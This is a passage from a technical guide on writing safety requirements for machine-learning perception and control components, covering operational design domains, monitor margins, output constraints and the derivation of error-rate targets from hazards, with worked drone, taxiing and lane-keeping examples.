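In the DLR design, the pilot covers this gap. The pilot always sees the camera image, and a warning light comes on when the system filters out images for lying outside the ODD. Torens and colleagues had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. In an automatic landing without a pilot, something else would have to protect people during those ten seconds. The operator could fence off the pad, the manufacturer could install a sensor beside it, or the team could train a second detector on images taken below 20 m and give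 it its own envelope. The team has to write a requirement for whichever option it chooses, because the detector's requirements end at 20 m.

The same goes for every other condition that lies inside the OD and outside the ODD. Above 50 m the remedy may be easy, since the aircraft can wait until it is lower to decide. Camera tilt is harder to handle because a multirotor aircraft tilts when it brakes. A hard stop above the pad could push the camera past 10° just when the system must check whether anyone is there. The team could require gentler braking, or a short hover before the system uses the detector's output.

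### Margins at a boundary

A monitor that raises its flag when the altimeter reads 20 m is too late, because the reading may be wrong and the aircraft keeps descending while the system reacts. The trigger has to lie above the limit:

> trigger height = limit + sensor error + descent speed × delay

With a limit of 20 m, a sensor error of 1 m, a descent speed of 2 m/s and a delay of 0.5 s, the trigger is at 20 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 22 m. When the altimeter reads 22 m, the aircraft may be at 21 m, in which case it reaches the 20 m limit half a second later.

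The delay must include the time the fallback needs to take over. If the fallback is a pilot who needs another five seconds to take control, the delay is 5.5 seconds and the trigger moves up to 32 m. The upper limit also needs a margin, so for a climb at 2 m/s with the same pilot, the trigger is at 50 − 1 − 11 = 38 m. The component's nominal range spans 30 m, but the system can now rely on it only between 32 and 38 m. A team that discovers this late has to find a faster fallback, restrict the vertical speed or retrain the network for a wider range.

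The sensor error has to include every source of error in the measurement. The DLR drone calculated its height above the ground by subtracting a map height from a satellite altitude, so the sensor error must include errors in the map. The requirement must also specify whether 1 m is a maximum or a typical error. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, about 16% of readings will be more than 1 m too high.

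ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for runtime assurance, gives only general guidance on setting such thresholds, according to Torens and colleagues. They suggest several warning levels before the component leaves its ODD, so that a pilot has time to prepare. A separate limit for switching back, such as allowing the component to resume only above 24 m, keeps small fluctuations around 22 m from switching it on and off repeatedly.

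### How envelopes fail

Some limits fail because nobody can measure them. The DLR flight trials required "good weather", but no instrument on the drone could determine whether the weather was good. The collision-avoidance table also excludes "adverse conditions" without defining them. A usable version might require visibility of at least 3 km and no rain or snow, as reported by the airport's weather station within the last ten minutes. If no sensor can check a condition, the requirement can assign the check to a person, just as the clinic has to check which patients IDx-DR may examine. The condition still belongs in the ODD, because the team needs it when choosing training data.

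Other envelopes include combinations of conditions for which there is no data. EASA calls a situation an edge case if it is rare on one parameter and a corner case if it is rare on at least two. Suppose 5% of a team's images come from above 45 m, 5% from speeds above 9 m/s and 5% from camera angles beyond 9°. Each range looks well covered on its own, but if the three are independent, only one image in 8,000 combines them all, and a set the size of DLR's would contain about one on average.

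The DLR trials left such gaps. The flights planned within the limits were all at 5 m/s and no higher than 40 m, although the ODD extends to 10 m/s and 50 m. The recall of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence of performance on a fast approach at 50 m. A team with such a gap can collect the missing images, or it can exclude the combination of high speed and height from the envelope by writing a dependency, such as "above 40 m, speed shall not exceed 5 m/s". If the table format has no room for the dependency, the team can add it below the table.

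The hardest failure to prevent is omitting a condition that nobody knew was important. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it satisfies every parameter in the ODD but would have fallen outside an ODD with one more parameter. The mannequins at Cochstedt stood upright on base plates, so the flights provide no evidence that the detector would find a person lying injured on the pad. The ODD has no parameter for posture, so that person would satisfy every limit, and a monitor that checks only the listed parameters would not flag them.

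Expert reviews and searches through other datasets can reveal some missing parameters before the system enters service. Torens and colleagues also use the geofence (a virtual boundary around the permitted flying area) to keep the drone over a small part of one airfield. This excludes many unfamiliar objects and backgrounds without anyone having to name them, although people, vehicles and snow can still enter the fenced area.

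### What practitioners find difficult

Engineers in industry run into the same problems. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each. The participants came mainly from five companies, in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and included developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager. The researchers sorted the participants' statements into 17 themes in six groups.

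Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for data variety or criteria for completeness. One had been told to collect data under "varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A third pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road. Three described the design domain as uncertain.

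The data team can work out much of what to collect from the distributions in a well-written ODD. If 3% of landings take place at dusk, a representative set of 10,000 images contains 300 dusk images. That may be too few to test the detector at dusk, so the team can also set a minimum number and weight each condition's results by its true share of landings when it calculates the overall error rate.

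The interviews also revealed that the design domain depends on the available data, while the data requirements depend on the design domain. DLR's choice of limits for the person detector is an example of this circularity. The *Formulating* paper finds EASA's guidance unclear on whether a team may derive an ODD from data it has already collected, and derives the ODD from the system's requirements instead. This is safer for a first draft, because a dataset can't reveal the conditions it lacks. If the data turns out to be insufficient, the team can then narrow the ranges, provided it makes another part of the system responsible for the conditions it removes.

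Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics, goals or boundary conditions for monitors. Four could treat the model only as a black box, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details. Interviewees also worried about the limited computing power in a car, and one reported that a second check on the model's detections blocked some correct ones. Another objected that safety now depended on the monitor instead of the model, when it should depend on both. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these difficulties are, but experienced people in several companies have them.

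*An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, gives an example of how data requirements and monitor requirements can support each other. If a detector needs a minimum image brightness to identify an object, engineers can write that minimum as a data requirement. A monitor can then measure average brightness during operation and raise an alarm when it drops below the same limit.

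Suppose tests show that a detector meets its required recall down to a brightness of 0.25 on DLR's scale (the figures here are invented). The data requirement would then specify enough training and test images between 0.25 and 0.35 to support that claim. The monitor might raise its alarm at 0.28, leaving a margin of 0.03 for differences between cameras and any dimming before the fallback takes over. If the data team later discards the darkest images because their labels are unreliable, the monitor's threshold has to rise, so the requirements file should link the threshold to the lower brightness limit of the data.

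An image can also pass a check on average brightness even though the part containing a person is darker than anything in the training data. For example, an image of a sunlit concrete pad may have an average brightness of 0.6 while a person stands in the deep shadow of a building at the pad's edge. For a person detector, the team would do better to divide each image into tiles and apply the minimum to every tile that covers the pad.

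## Choosing the form of an output constraint

Once the envelope is settled, the team can write the second term of the contract, the bound B on the component's output. For the shower, B was one temperature that a thermometer could check. Most learned components have no such limit, because nobody can write down the right output for every input. The team can still write a set of output constraints that each rule out some wrong outputs. These constraints take several common forms, and each form lets different errors through.

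Many of the examples below use TaxiNet, a research network for aircraft on the ground. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's heading error and its distance from the taxiway's centreline (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2023). A controller uses these estimates to steer. The figures in the sample requirements are invented unless a source is named.

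### Partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki use "partial specification" for a rule that every input-output pair must satisfy, even if the rule does not settle the output. They illustrate it with "pedestrian", a word nobody can define completely. A necessary condition, such as being less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall, holds for every pedestrian. A sufficient condition, such as having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, in a standing posture, holds only for pedestrians. A person in a wheelchair meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

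Necessary and sufficient conditions expose opposite errors. If a detector reports a pedestrian 4 m tall, the height rule reveals a false alarm, but it cannot reveal a missed pedestrian because a miss produces no output to measure. A sufficient condition could reveal a miss, since the detector has to report every object that meets it. But a program that applies the condition has to find legs and arms in the image, and nobody can define those completely either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. It makes rules against misses harder to write than rules against false alarms, although misses are usually more dangerous.

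*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had suggested filtering out false detections with a pedestrian height limit of 9 feet. The tallest person on record stood 8 feet 11 inches, so only the 9-foot limit, not an 8-foot one, is strictly a necessary condition. The measured height also depends on the estimated distance. If the system overestimates the distance by 25%, a person 2 m tall seems to be 2.5 m (about 8.2 feet) tall, and an 8-foot filter removes a real pedestrian.

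Experts writing such rules from memory will forget cases. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) instead collect the attributes that most often accompany pedestrians, such as a wheelchair. They build a partial specification from these attributes and use it to extend the dataset.

### Range and rate limits

> The estimated distance from the centreline shall lie between −10 m and +10 m and shall change by no more than 0.5 m between successive images.

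A few lines of ordinary code can check every output against a range limit without knowing the aircraft's true position. The check is weak, since a network that always reports 0 m passes it. A programmer can also satisfy the limit by clipping the output, but this turns an absurd estimate of 40 m into 10 m and hides evidence of the fault. Requirements for an estimate should therefore specify that the component marks out-of-range values as invalid.

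A limit on the output is easily confused with a limit on the system. *Assumption Generation* includes the property that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, which means staying within 8 m of the centreline. This property limits the aircraft's true position, and keeping the position estimates within 8 m does not guarantee it. To connect the two, the team has to bound the difference between the estimated and true positions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses bounds of this kind, called perception contracts, to correct a vision module's output so that the controller still keeps the vehicle safe.

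### Consistency with physics and earlier outputs

The rate limit of 0.5 m comes from the aircraft's motion. At 5 m/s and a heading error of up to 10°, the aircraft moves sideways at no more than 5 × sin 10° = 0.87 m/s, or 0.09 m between images at ten images a second. If each estimate may be wrong by 0.2 m in either direction, two successive estimates can differ by 0.09 + 0.4 = 0.49 m without any fault. Over a whole second the same sum gives 0.87 + 0.4 = 1.27 m, which supports a second requirement:

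> Over any period of one second, the estimated distance shall change by no more than 1.3 m.

An estimate that drifts by 0.4 m per image satisfies the first limit but violates the second. The team can also compare the two outputs. If the estimated distance grows steadily while the estimated heading error stays at zero, one of the estimates is wrong.

Consistency checks miss errors that stay constant. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 3 m too far to the left. The controller steers until the estimated distance is zero, so the aircraft taxis 3 m to the right of the centreline while successive estimates agree. These checks can also reject correct outputs. The network has no earlier detections of a child who steps out from behind a parked van, so a rule that rejects sudden appearances would delay braking.

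### Agreement with a reference function

Collins Aerospace could use the conventional algorithm that its cruise-level network replaced as a reference:

> For at least 99.9% of inputs in the ODD, the recommended level shall require at most 1% more fuel than the level the reference algorithm selects.

The tolerance is in fuel rather than altitude because two altitudes may be almost equally good, and a network that picks the slightly worse one has made no meaningful error.

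A network that reproduces the reference also reproduces its errors. If a distance reference can be off by up to 0.3 m and the requirement allows the network to differ from it by 0.5 m, the network can be off by up to 0.8 m and still meet the requirement. The comparison also penalizes the network when it is right and the reference is wrong.

When no conventional program can perform the network's full task, one may still be able to perform a simpler, more conservative version of it. Salay and Czarnecki point out that conventional software with radar and lidar can detect obstacles, and that every pedestrian is an obstacle. A requirement could therefore forbid the network to report a clear road wherever the obstacle detector finds something. The car will then sometimes brake for harmless objects, such as an empty box. The substitution fails if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles,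 because the detector cannot distinguish a person from an object.

### Stability when irrelevant details change

> Changing the brightness of an image by up to 10% shall not change the estimated distance by more than 0.2 m.

Salay and Czarnecki define an invariant as a change g to the input that does not change the output, so that F(g(x)) = F(x) for every input x. In an equivariant, the output undergoes a corresponding change g′, so that F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)). If the contents of an image move one pixel to the right, the answer to "is there a pedestrian?" should stay the same, but the box drawn around the pedestrian should also move one pixel to the right.

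These tests need no labels because the team only compares the network's outputs before and after the change. For the same reason, they cannot show that either output was right, and a network that always reports 0 m would pass them.

"The component shall be robust to weather" is not testable. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found no agreed formal definition of robustness, so the requirement has to name the change, its size and the permitted effect on the output. The change can be to the content of an image as well as to its brightness or noise. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, require a network that recognises eyeglasses to keep doing so when the wearer has a hat or a moustache. They chose these combinations from those that are rare in the data.

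### What a person can still see

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human vision to set how large a change to an image the component should tolerate. Under this approach, a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the component's.

They measure visual change on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, score 0. For the rest, the score is 1 minus a standard measure of how much visual information survives. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. Some of the images had added frost, blur, noise or one of five other changes. The researchers then found the degree of change at which human performance dropped significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to 0.84, which gives this requirement:

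> For images with added frost and a visual change of at most 0.84, the component shall recognise cars at least as accurately as in the original images.

A second requirement is that the component's answers stay consistent with its own answers on the originals. This requirement can be tested without labels, and its limit for frost is 0.91.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the shortfall was often small. Classifiers for the higher-resolution images lost roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, while those for low-resolution images lost up to 8 points. The test is very strict because it allows no loss at all. Even a network whose accuracy truly stayed the same would fail about 19 times in 20, because the upper confidence limit on its loss would usually be above zero. A team could use the same method but permit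 a loss of, say, half a percentage point.

The accuracy requirement is relative, so a poor network can meet it. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network passes because it classifies a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness. The team therefore also needs an absolute error rate. The thresholds apply only to one task and one kind of image. On the low-resolution set, for example, the limit for frost fell to 0.61. This form of constraint also places no requirement on the component where people fail too, as they may with a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

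### Error rates with a stated confidence

> No more than 1% of images in the ODD shall have a distance estimate that is wrong by more than 1 m, and this shall be shown with 95% confidence.

This form covers the constant 3 m offset and the network that always reports 0 m, both of which the less demanding checks miss. It requires test images with known true positions, drawn from the distribution expected in operation. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the sample is lucky. If the images are independent, 299 without a breach are enough to support this requirement, because a network with a 1% error rate would pass all of them only about 5% of the time.

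*SAVER* (2024) applies a probabilistic limit to the whole taxiing system. The simulated aircraft starts 5 m off the centreline and must be within 1 m of it after 100 m, with at least 90% probability. The system did not meet this limit when random noise was added to the camera images.

A maximum error rate does not limit how many errors can occur in a row. At ten images a second, a 1% error rate allows 360 errors in an hour. These may do no harm if they are spread out, but 360 in a row would leave the aircraft without a usable position for 36 seconds. The rate also counts every error equally, although missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less serious than missing one in the car's path. Shahbeigi and Hawkins therefore warn that high recall does not by itself make a component safe.

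It also matters where in the sentence the probability goes, a question considered in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a vehicle strays onto the runway (an incursion) in one landing out of 1,000. A component that never detects anything then satisfies "With a probability of at least 99%, if there is an incursion, the component detects it", because 99.9% of landings have no incursion. The same component fails "If there is an incursion, the component detects it with a probability of at least 99%", because this wording applies the 99% only to landings with an incursion.

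### The FAA's six characteristics

Bezzecchi and colleagues list six model characteristics on which the FAA wants applicants to base their requirements. Each can become a requirement for the taxiing network:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | On the labelled modelling data, 99% of distance estimates shall be within 0.5 m of the label |
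| Behaviour | The outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Inside the ODD, the component shall output a distance and a heading error; outside it, the component shall output "invalid" |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions in use | At airports absent from the modelling data, the average error shall not exceed 0.3 m |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good an output is | Each estimate shall come with an interval that contains the true distance in at least 95% of cases |
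| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | A 10% change in brightness shall not move the estimate by more than 0.2 m |
| Data completeness | Modelling data covers the domain of valid inputs | The data shall include at least 500 images for each permitted combination of light, surface and speed band |

"Precision" here differs from the detection measure of the same name in the DLR flight trials. "Confidence" is easier to misread because it can mean either the score a network attaches to one output, as in the table, or the statistical strength of a test result. A requirement should specify which. Data completeness constrains the dataset instead of the output, so it supports the other five but doesn't replace any of them.

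### Why "when X, the component shall Y" falls short

Engineers often write requirements from sentence templates. According to *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), Rolls-Royce developed one widely used set, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS). A requirement in this style might read, "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall send their positions to the lane tracker." This doesn't limit the error in those positions, so a detector that sends positions 2 m from the real markings complies. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show this gap.

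Their group at the University of York proposes a longer template, which the taxiing network could fill in as follows:

| Field | What it fixes | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | Dry taxiway, daylight, up to 5 m/s |
| Condition | When it applies | Whenever the centreline is in view |
| Metric | The measured quantity | Error in the estimated distance |
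| Relation and threshold | The limit | Shall not exceed 1 m |
| Number of inputs | The window for judging a breach | For more than 10 consecutive images |
| Failure probability | How often a breach may occur | At most 1 in 100,000 taxi runs |
| Confidence | How sure the team must be | 95% |

The number-of-inputs field limits consecutive errors, which a plain error rate does not. In the York group's lane-keeping example, the sideways error may not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames. The team still needs to limit the overall error rate, because a network that repeatedly gets ten images wrong and then one right would never breach the taxiing requirement, although 91% of its outputs would be wrong. The York group leaves the confidence field for later work. It describes the field both as the share of the time a condition must hold and as uncertainty about the requirement, so anyone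 who adopts the template has to define it.

Other researchers are adding probability to formal requirement languages. FRET, a NASA tool, translates structured English into logic that analysis software can check. Mavridou and colleagues added a probability field and could then express 334 of 391 requirements from the literature and an industrial partner. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses the extended language for a robot that helps people dress. FRET still has no field for statistical confidence, so the team has to record it separately.

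FRET also exposes an ambiguity in the word "when". In its language, "when a person is on the pad" applies the requirement only at the moment the person appears, while "whenever" applies it for as long as they stay. A detector that reports someone once and then loses them could meet the first version and fail the second. But the tool cannot catch a wrong number. One runway requirement in the paper requires a detection probability above 0.99% in its English version and above 0.9999 in its formal one.

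The older templates remain useful for simpler requirements. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) found that EARS could capture 37% to 79% of the requirement-related sentences in documents about models and datasets, and that it worked well for interfaces and intended users.

### Matching the form to the function

| Function | Main constraint | Useful additions | What can still go wrong |
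|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: what is there? | Error rate with confidence, plus a limit on consecutive errors | Stability, human-referenced limits, physical consistency | Errors in conditions that are rare in the test data |
| Prediction: what will happen next? | How often the predicted range contains the real outcome, plus a limit on its width | Physical limits on motion, a simple reference prediction | A sudden change in behaviour |
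| Control: what should the system do? | Range and rate limits, plus actions forbidden in stated situations | Agreement with a conventional controller | A permitted command based on a wrong picture of the scene |

For perception, the simple checks can support an error-rate requirement but cannot replace it, because none of them compares the output with the truth. Predictions are easier to check because the outcome can be observed later. If a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, a recording of those two seconds shows whether it was right. The team might require the predicted area to contain the pedestrian in 99% of cases. It must also limit the area's size, since a network that predicts "somewhere within 100 m" would otherwise pass.

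Absolute limits work best for control tasks, because engineers can often name commands that are wrong whatever else is true. Mozumder and colleagues, for example, write a rule that a driving network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is less than 10 m ahead in the same lane. They made the rule apply in fewer situations than Virginia's law on following distance, and demand less of the network, so that any breach of the rule would also break the law. An image generator tuned on driving scenes then produces test images that match the rule's condition, so each test is tied to a requirement.

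The 10 m rule also needs a minimum speed. The researchers interpret the law using following gaps of two to four seconds, and at 5 m/s (18 km/h) a two-second gap is exactly 10 m. Below that speed, a driver 9 m behind another car may lawfully accelerate, as drivers do when a queue starts to move. Without a condition such as "above 5 m/s", normal driving in traffic would violate the requirement.

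## Deriving the numbers from the hazard

The York group's template has fields for a threshold, a number of inputs and a failure probability, but engineers have to derive the figures from the hazard. They set an acceptable rate for the harm, then divide that rate among the components that could cause the harm. Each component's share is its failure budget. The engineers then have to convert this budget, usually a rate per hour, into something a developer can measure on a test set, such as recall.

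In their lane-centring case, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive such metrics step by step from a single hazard, which few published studies do. A reader can check most of the steps with a calculator, and several are wrong.

### The lane-centring case

The car is 1.8 m wide and drives at 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a highway lane 3.7 m wide. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane or hits something.

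| Level | Requirement | Permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in lateral position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 s | Not stated |
| Lane detector | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames pass without a detection | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
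| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared error below 0.66 m | Not applicable |

A centred car has 0.95 m of free lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m. The 94 frames correspond to 0.94 s, which implies 100 frames per second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 s, in which the car travels 44 m.

In the lane-centring case, a single wrong frame does no harm, and the car is in danger only after more than a second of errors. This tolerance makes the task look feasible. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the error rate of leading image classifiers at about 1 in 100, and argues that even one error in 10⁸ images would be too many for a car that may fail only once in 10⁹, but this comparison treats every wrong image as a failure of the car. How much the tolerance helps depends on whether errors occur one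 at a time or in long runs.

### Independent and persistent errors

Shahbeigi and colleagues allow the network to detect nothing in up to 79.8% of frames. This figure follows if each frame fails independently with probability p, so that the probability of 94 failures in a row is p⁹⁴. Keeping that probability at or below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ requires p ≤ 0.798.

But at 100 frames per second the car moves only 31 cm between images, so whatever causes a miss in one frame will probably cause a miss in the next, as with the DLR drone's images. In the extreme case, the first miss guarantees the other 93. The probability of missing all 94 frames then equals the probability of the first miss, so p must be at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than a billion times smaller than 0.798.

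Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a run of errors begins at a given frame with probability p, and each failed frame is followed by another with probability r. The probability of a run of 143 frames is then p × r¹⁴², which has to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰:

| Chance that another failure follows (r) | Average length of a run | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 frames (0.1 s) | 1 in 530 |
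| 0.95 | 20 frames (0.2 s) | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0.99 | 100 frames (1 s) | 1 in 400 million |
| 1 | Never ends | 1 in 1.7 billion |

Increasing r from 0.90 to 0.95 makes the per-frame target about 2,000 times stricter, so a team has to measure how long its network's errors last before it can set one.

Shahbeigi and colleagues say that developers cannot use probabilities to justify a failure that certain inputs always trigger, and must eliminate it. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the safety process has to start again. This rule needs a tighter definition of "reproducible", because a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, so every error on a test set is reproducible.

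### Where the derivation breaks down

For failures that persist only partly, the paper uses a model in which the failure probability grows by 5% with each frame and the cumulative probability over 143 frames stays below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. It reports that the initial failure probability must be below 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973.

The stated model does not support the figure of 0.027, and its most natural readings give very different results. If the grown probability p × 1.05¹⁴³ has to stay below the limit, p can be at most 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. If the sum over all frames has to stay below it, p can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying the 143 growing probabilities together does produce 0.027, but the values exceed 1 from the 76th frame onward, which is impossible for a probability, and the last exceeds 27. Capping them at 1 raises the answer to about 0.24.

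The paper then accepts an accuracy of 0.889 instead of 0.973, which permits about four times as many errors. It says the stricter figure was balanced against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but gives no number for either. Mitigations can justify a looser target if the team shows how much risk they remove, but validation results can't, because they describe what the network achieves, and the hazard is the same whether or not the network can meet the target.

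The recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 are also inconsistent with the limit of 0.027 on missed and false detections combined. If a share m of the frames contains markings, the network misses markings in 0.090m of all frames and makes false detections in about 0.005m. The total stays within 0.027 only if markings appear in at most 29% of frames, but on a highway they are in view almost all the time. If they appear in 95% of frames, the combined error is 9%. This satisfies the relaxed accuracy of 0.889, but meeting the 0.027 limit would require a recall of at least 0.972, even with no false detections.

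The final metric limits a mean squared error to 0.66 m, although a squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 m², a constant error of 0.8 m would pass, because its square is 0.64 m², even though the error exceeds the original 0.66 m in every frame. Limiting the square root of the mean to 0.66 m corrects the unit, but one frame in 100 could still be off by 6.6 m if the others were exact. Counting consecutive frames with an error above 0.66 m, as the perception requirement does, would be simpler.

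The 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ also has a unit problem. The paper applies it to a single stretch of 143 frames, and an hour contains about 2,500 such stretches. Together they would permit 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, about 320 times the budget of the entire perception function. If the figure is meant per hour, the probability of failure in each stretch must be at most 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. For independent errors, this lowers the limit only from 0.798 to 0.73, but for persistent errors it makes the target 2,500 times stricter.

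The model-level thresholds are not worth copying, but the levels of the chain still are, because they show which question the team has to answer at each point.

### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a derivation whose main numbers are correct. Its example system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs, and alerts the pilots if they approach a restricted area. The pilots are also looking for the signs themselves, so a missed alert counts as a minor failure, which is allowed once per 1,000 flight hours.

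Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine to cause a hazard. The tree gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each approach to a sign.

During the approach, the network examines 12 images, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six. The system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where p is the miss rate per image and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, where the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. An earlier analysis of the same system allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only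 five detections. By Pai's formula, the system would then miss twice as many signs as the budget permits.

Successive images of one sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Pai argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them on real image sequences. This works as long as the contract includes both the limit per sign and the limit per image. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is faded and a network misses it in every image, but misses each of the other signs in only 5% of images. The network's average miss rate is 5.1%, about half of what Pai permits, but it overlooks one sign in 1,000, which is five times the budget. Pai's list contains both limits, so a test with enough different signs would reveal the fault, whereas a supplier given only the limit per image would pass.

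### The procedure from hazard to metric

The York group had already described this work in its AMLAS method, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method has six stages, from defining the component's scope to deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

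AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input from the system's safety engineers. It always calls for both performance and robustness requirements, which must cover the outputs identified as dangerous in the safety assessment. Its sample requirements include detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating a feature within 5 pixels, but it doesn't calculate either figure from a hazard.

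Two later publications, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) and *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), outline the missing calculation for a car that has to obey stop signs. Engineers decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, divide by the number it encounters over that distance, and work out how many frames the car needs to recognise each one. The resulting requirements are to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, and to locate it within 1.2 m. Neither publication gives the permitted number of missed signs, so readers cannot check the 95% figure. If that figure is an average over all signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 completely and detects the rest in every frame would meet the requirement.

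A number can easily lose its meaning between documents, as the limit on false detections did. Paterson and colleagues require a false detection in less than 1% of frames. In Hawkins's version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, that permits a detector that reports a non-existent sign in 98% of frames.

Both publications then combine the requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score for finding, classifying and locating objects. The original AMLAS guidance warns against relying too heavily on one measure. A combined score can stay above 0.90 while missed signs increase and false detections fall, so the original limits must still apply.

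The table completes the stop-sign calculation with invented figures:

| Step | What the team decides | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Which wrong output leads to harm | A missed sign sends the car through a junction |
| Tolerable rate | How often this may happen | Once per million miles; with a sign every two miles, 2 in a million signs |
| Failure budget | The component's share | Half, or 1 in a million signs |
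| Harmful sequence | How many errors it takes | 31 misses in 40 frames, because the car needs 10 detections |
| Correlation | How errors cluster | 90% of the budget for signs missed throughout, 10% for scattered misses |
| Model metric | What developers test | At most 9 in 10 million signs missed throughout; for the rest, at most 35% of frames missed |

Developers could meet the 35% limit easily. Almost all the difficulty is in the limit on signs that the network never detects. To check that limit, developers need images of many different signs rather than more frames of the same signs.

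Other work supplies methods for individual steps. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adapts a specification for safety-related sensors, which uses the rate at which the system calls on the component to convert an hourly limit on dangerous failures into an acceptable probability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses fault trees to derive targets for the system's parts from the system's overall target. It adds that the network may need several rounds of retraining to reach its target, and engineers may also improve other parts to make the total risk tolerable. In the lane-centring case, the engineers could have kept the relaxed accuracy of 0.889 by giving the lane detector a larger budget and another part a correspondingly smaller one.

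### Why average accuracy hides dangerous cases

Suppose a lane detector fails in 2.1% of frames in ordinary light and in 60% of frames when the car drives into low sun on a wet road, which makes up 1% of its driving. Its overall accuracy is 97.3%, the figure that Shahbeigi and colleagues derived. But runs of 143 bad frames are likely in low sun, because the detector fails in most frames there and the glare may last for minutes.

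An average also counts harmless errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and a false detection by how much speed the car would lose. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. A developer could therefore improve the average considerably without removing any critical errors.

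A component's average measured performance depends on the mix of conditions in the test. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) added difficult cases to the test data for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector, and measured performance fell for both.

### A separate threshold for each condition

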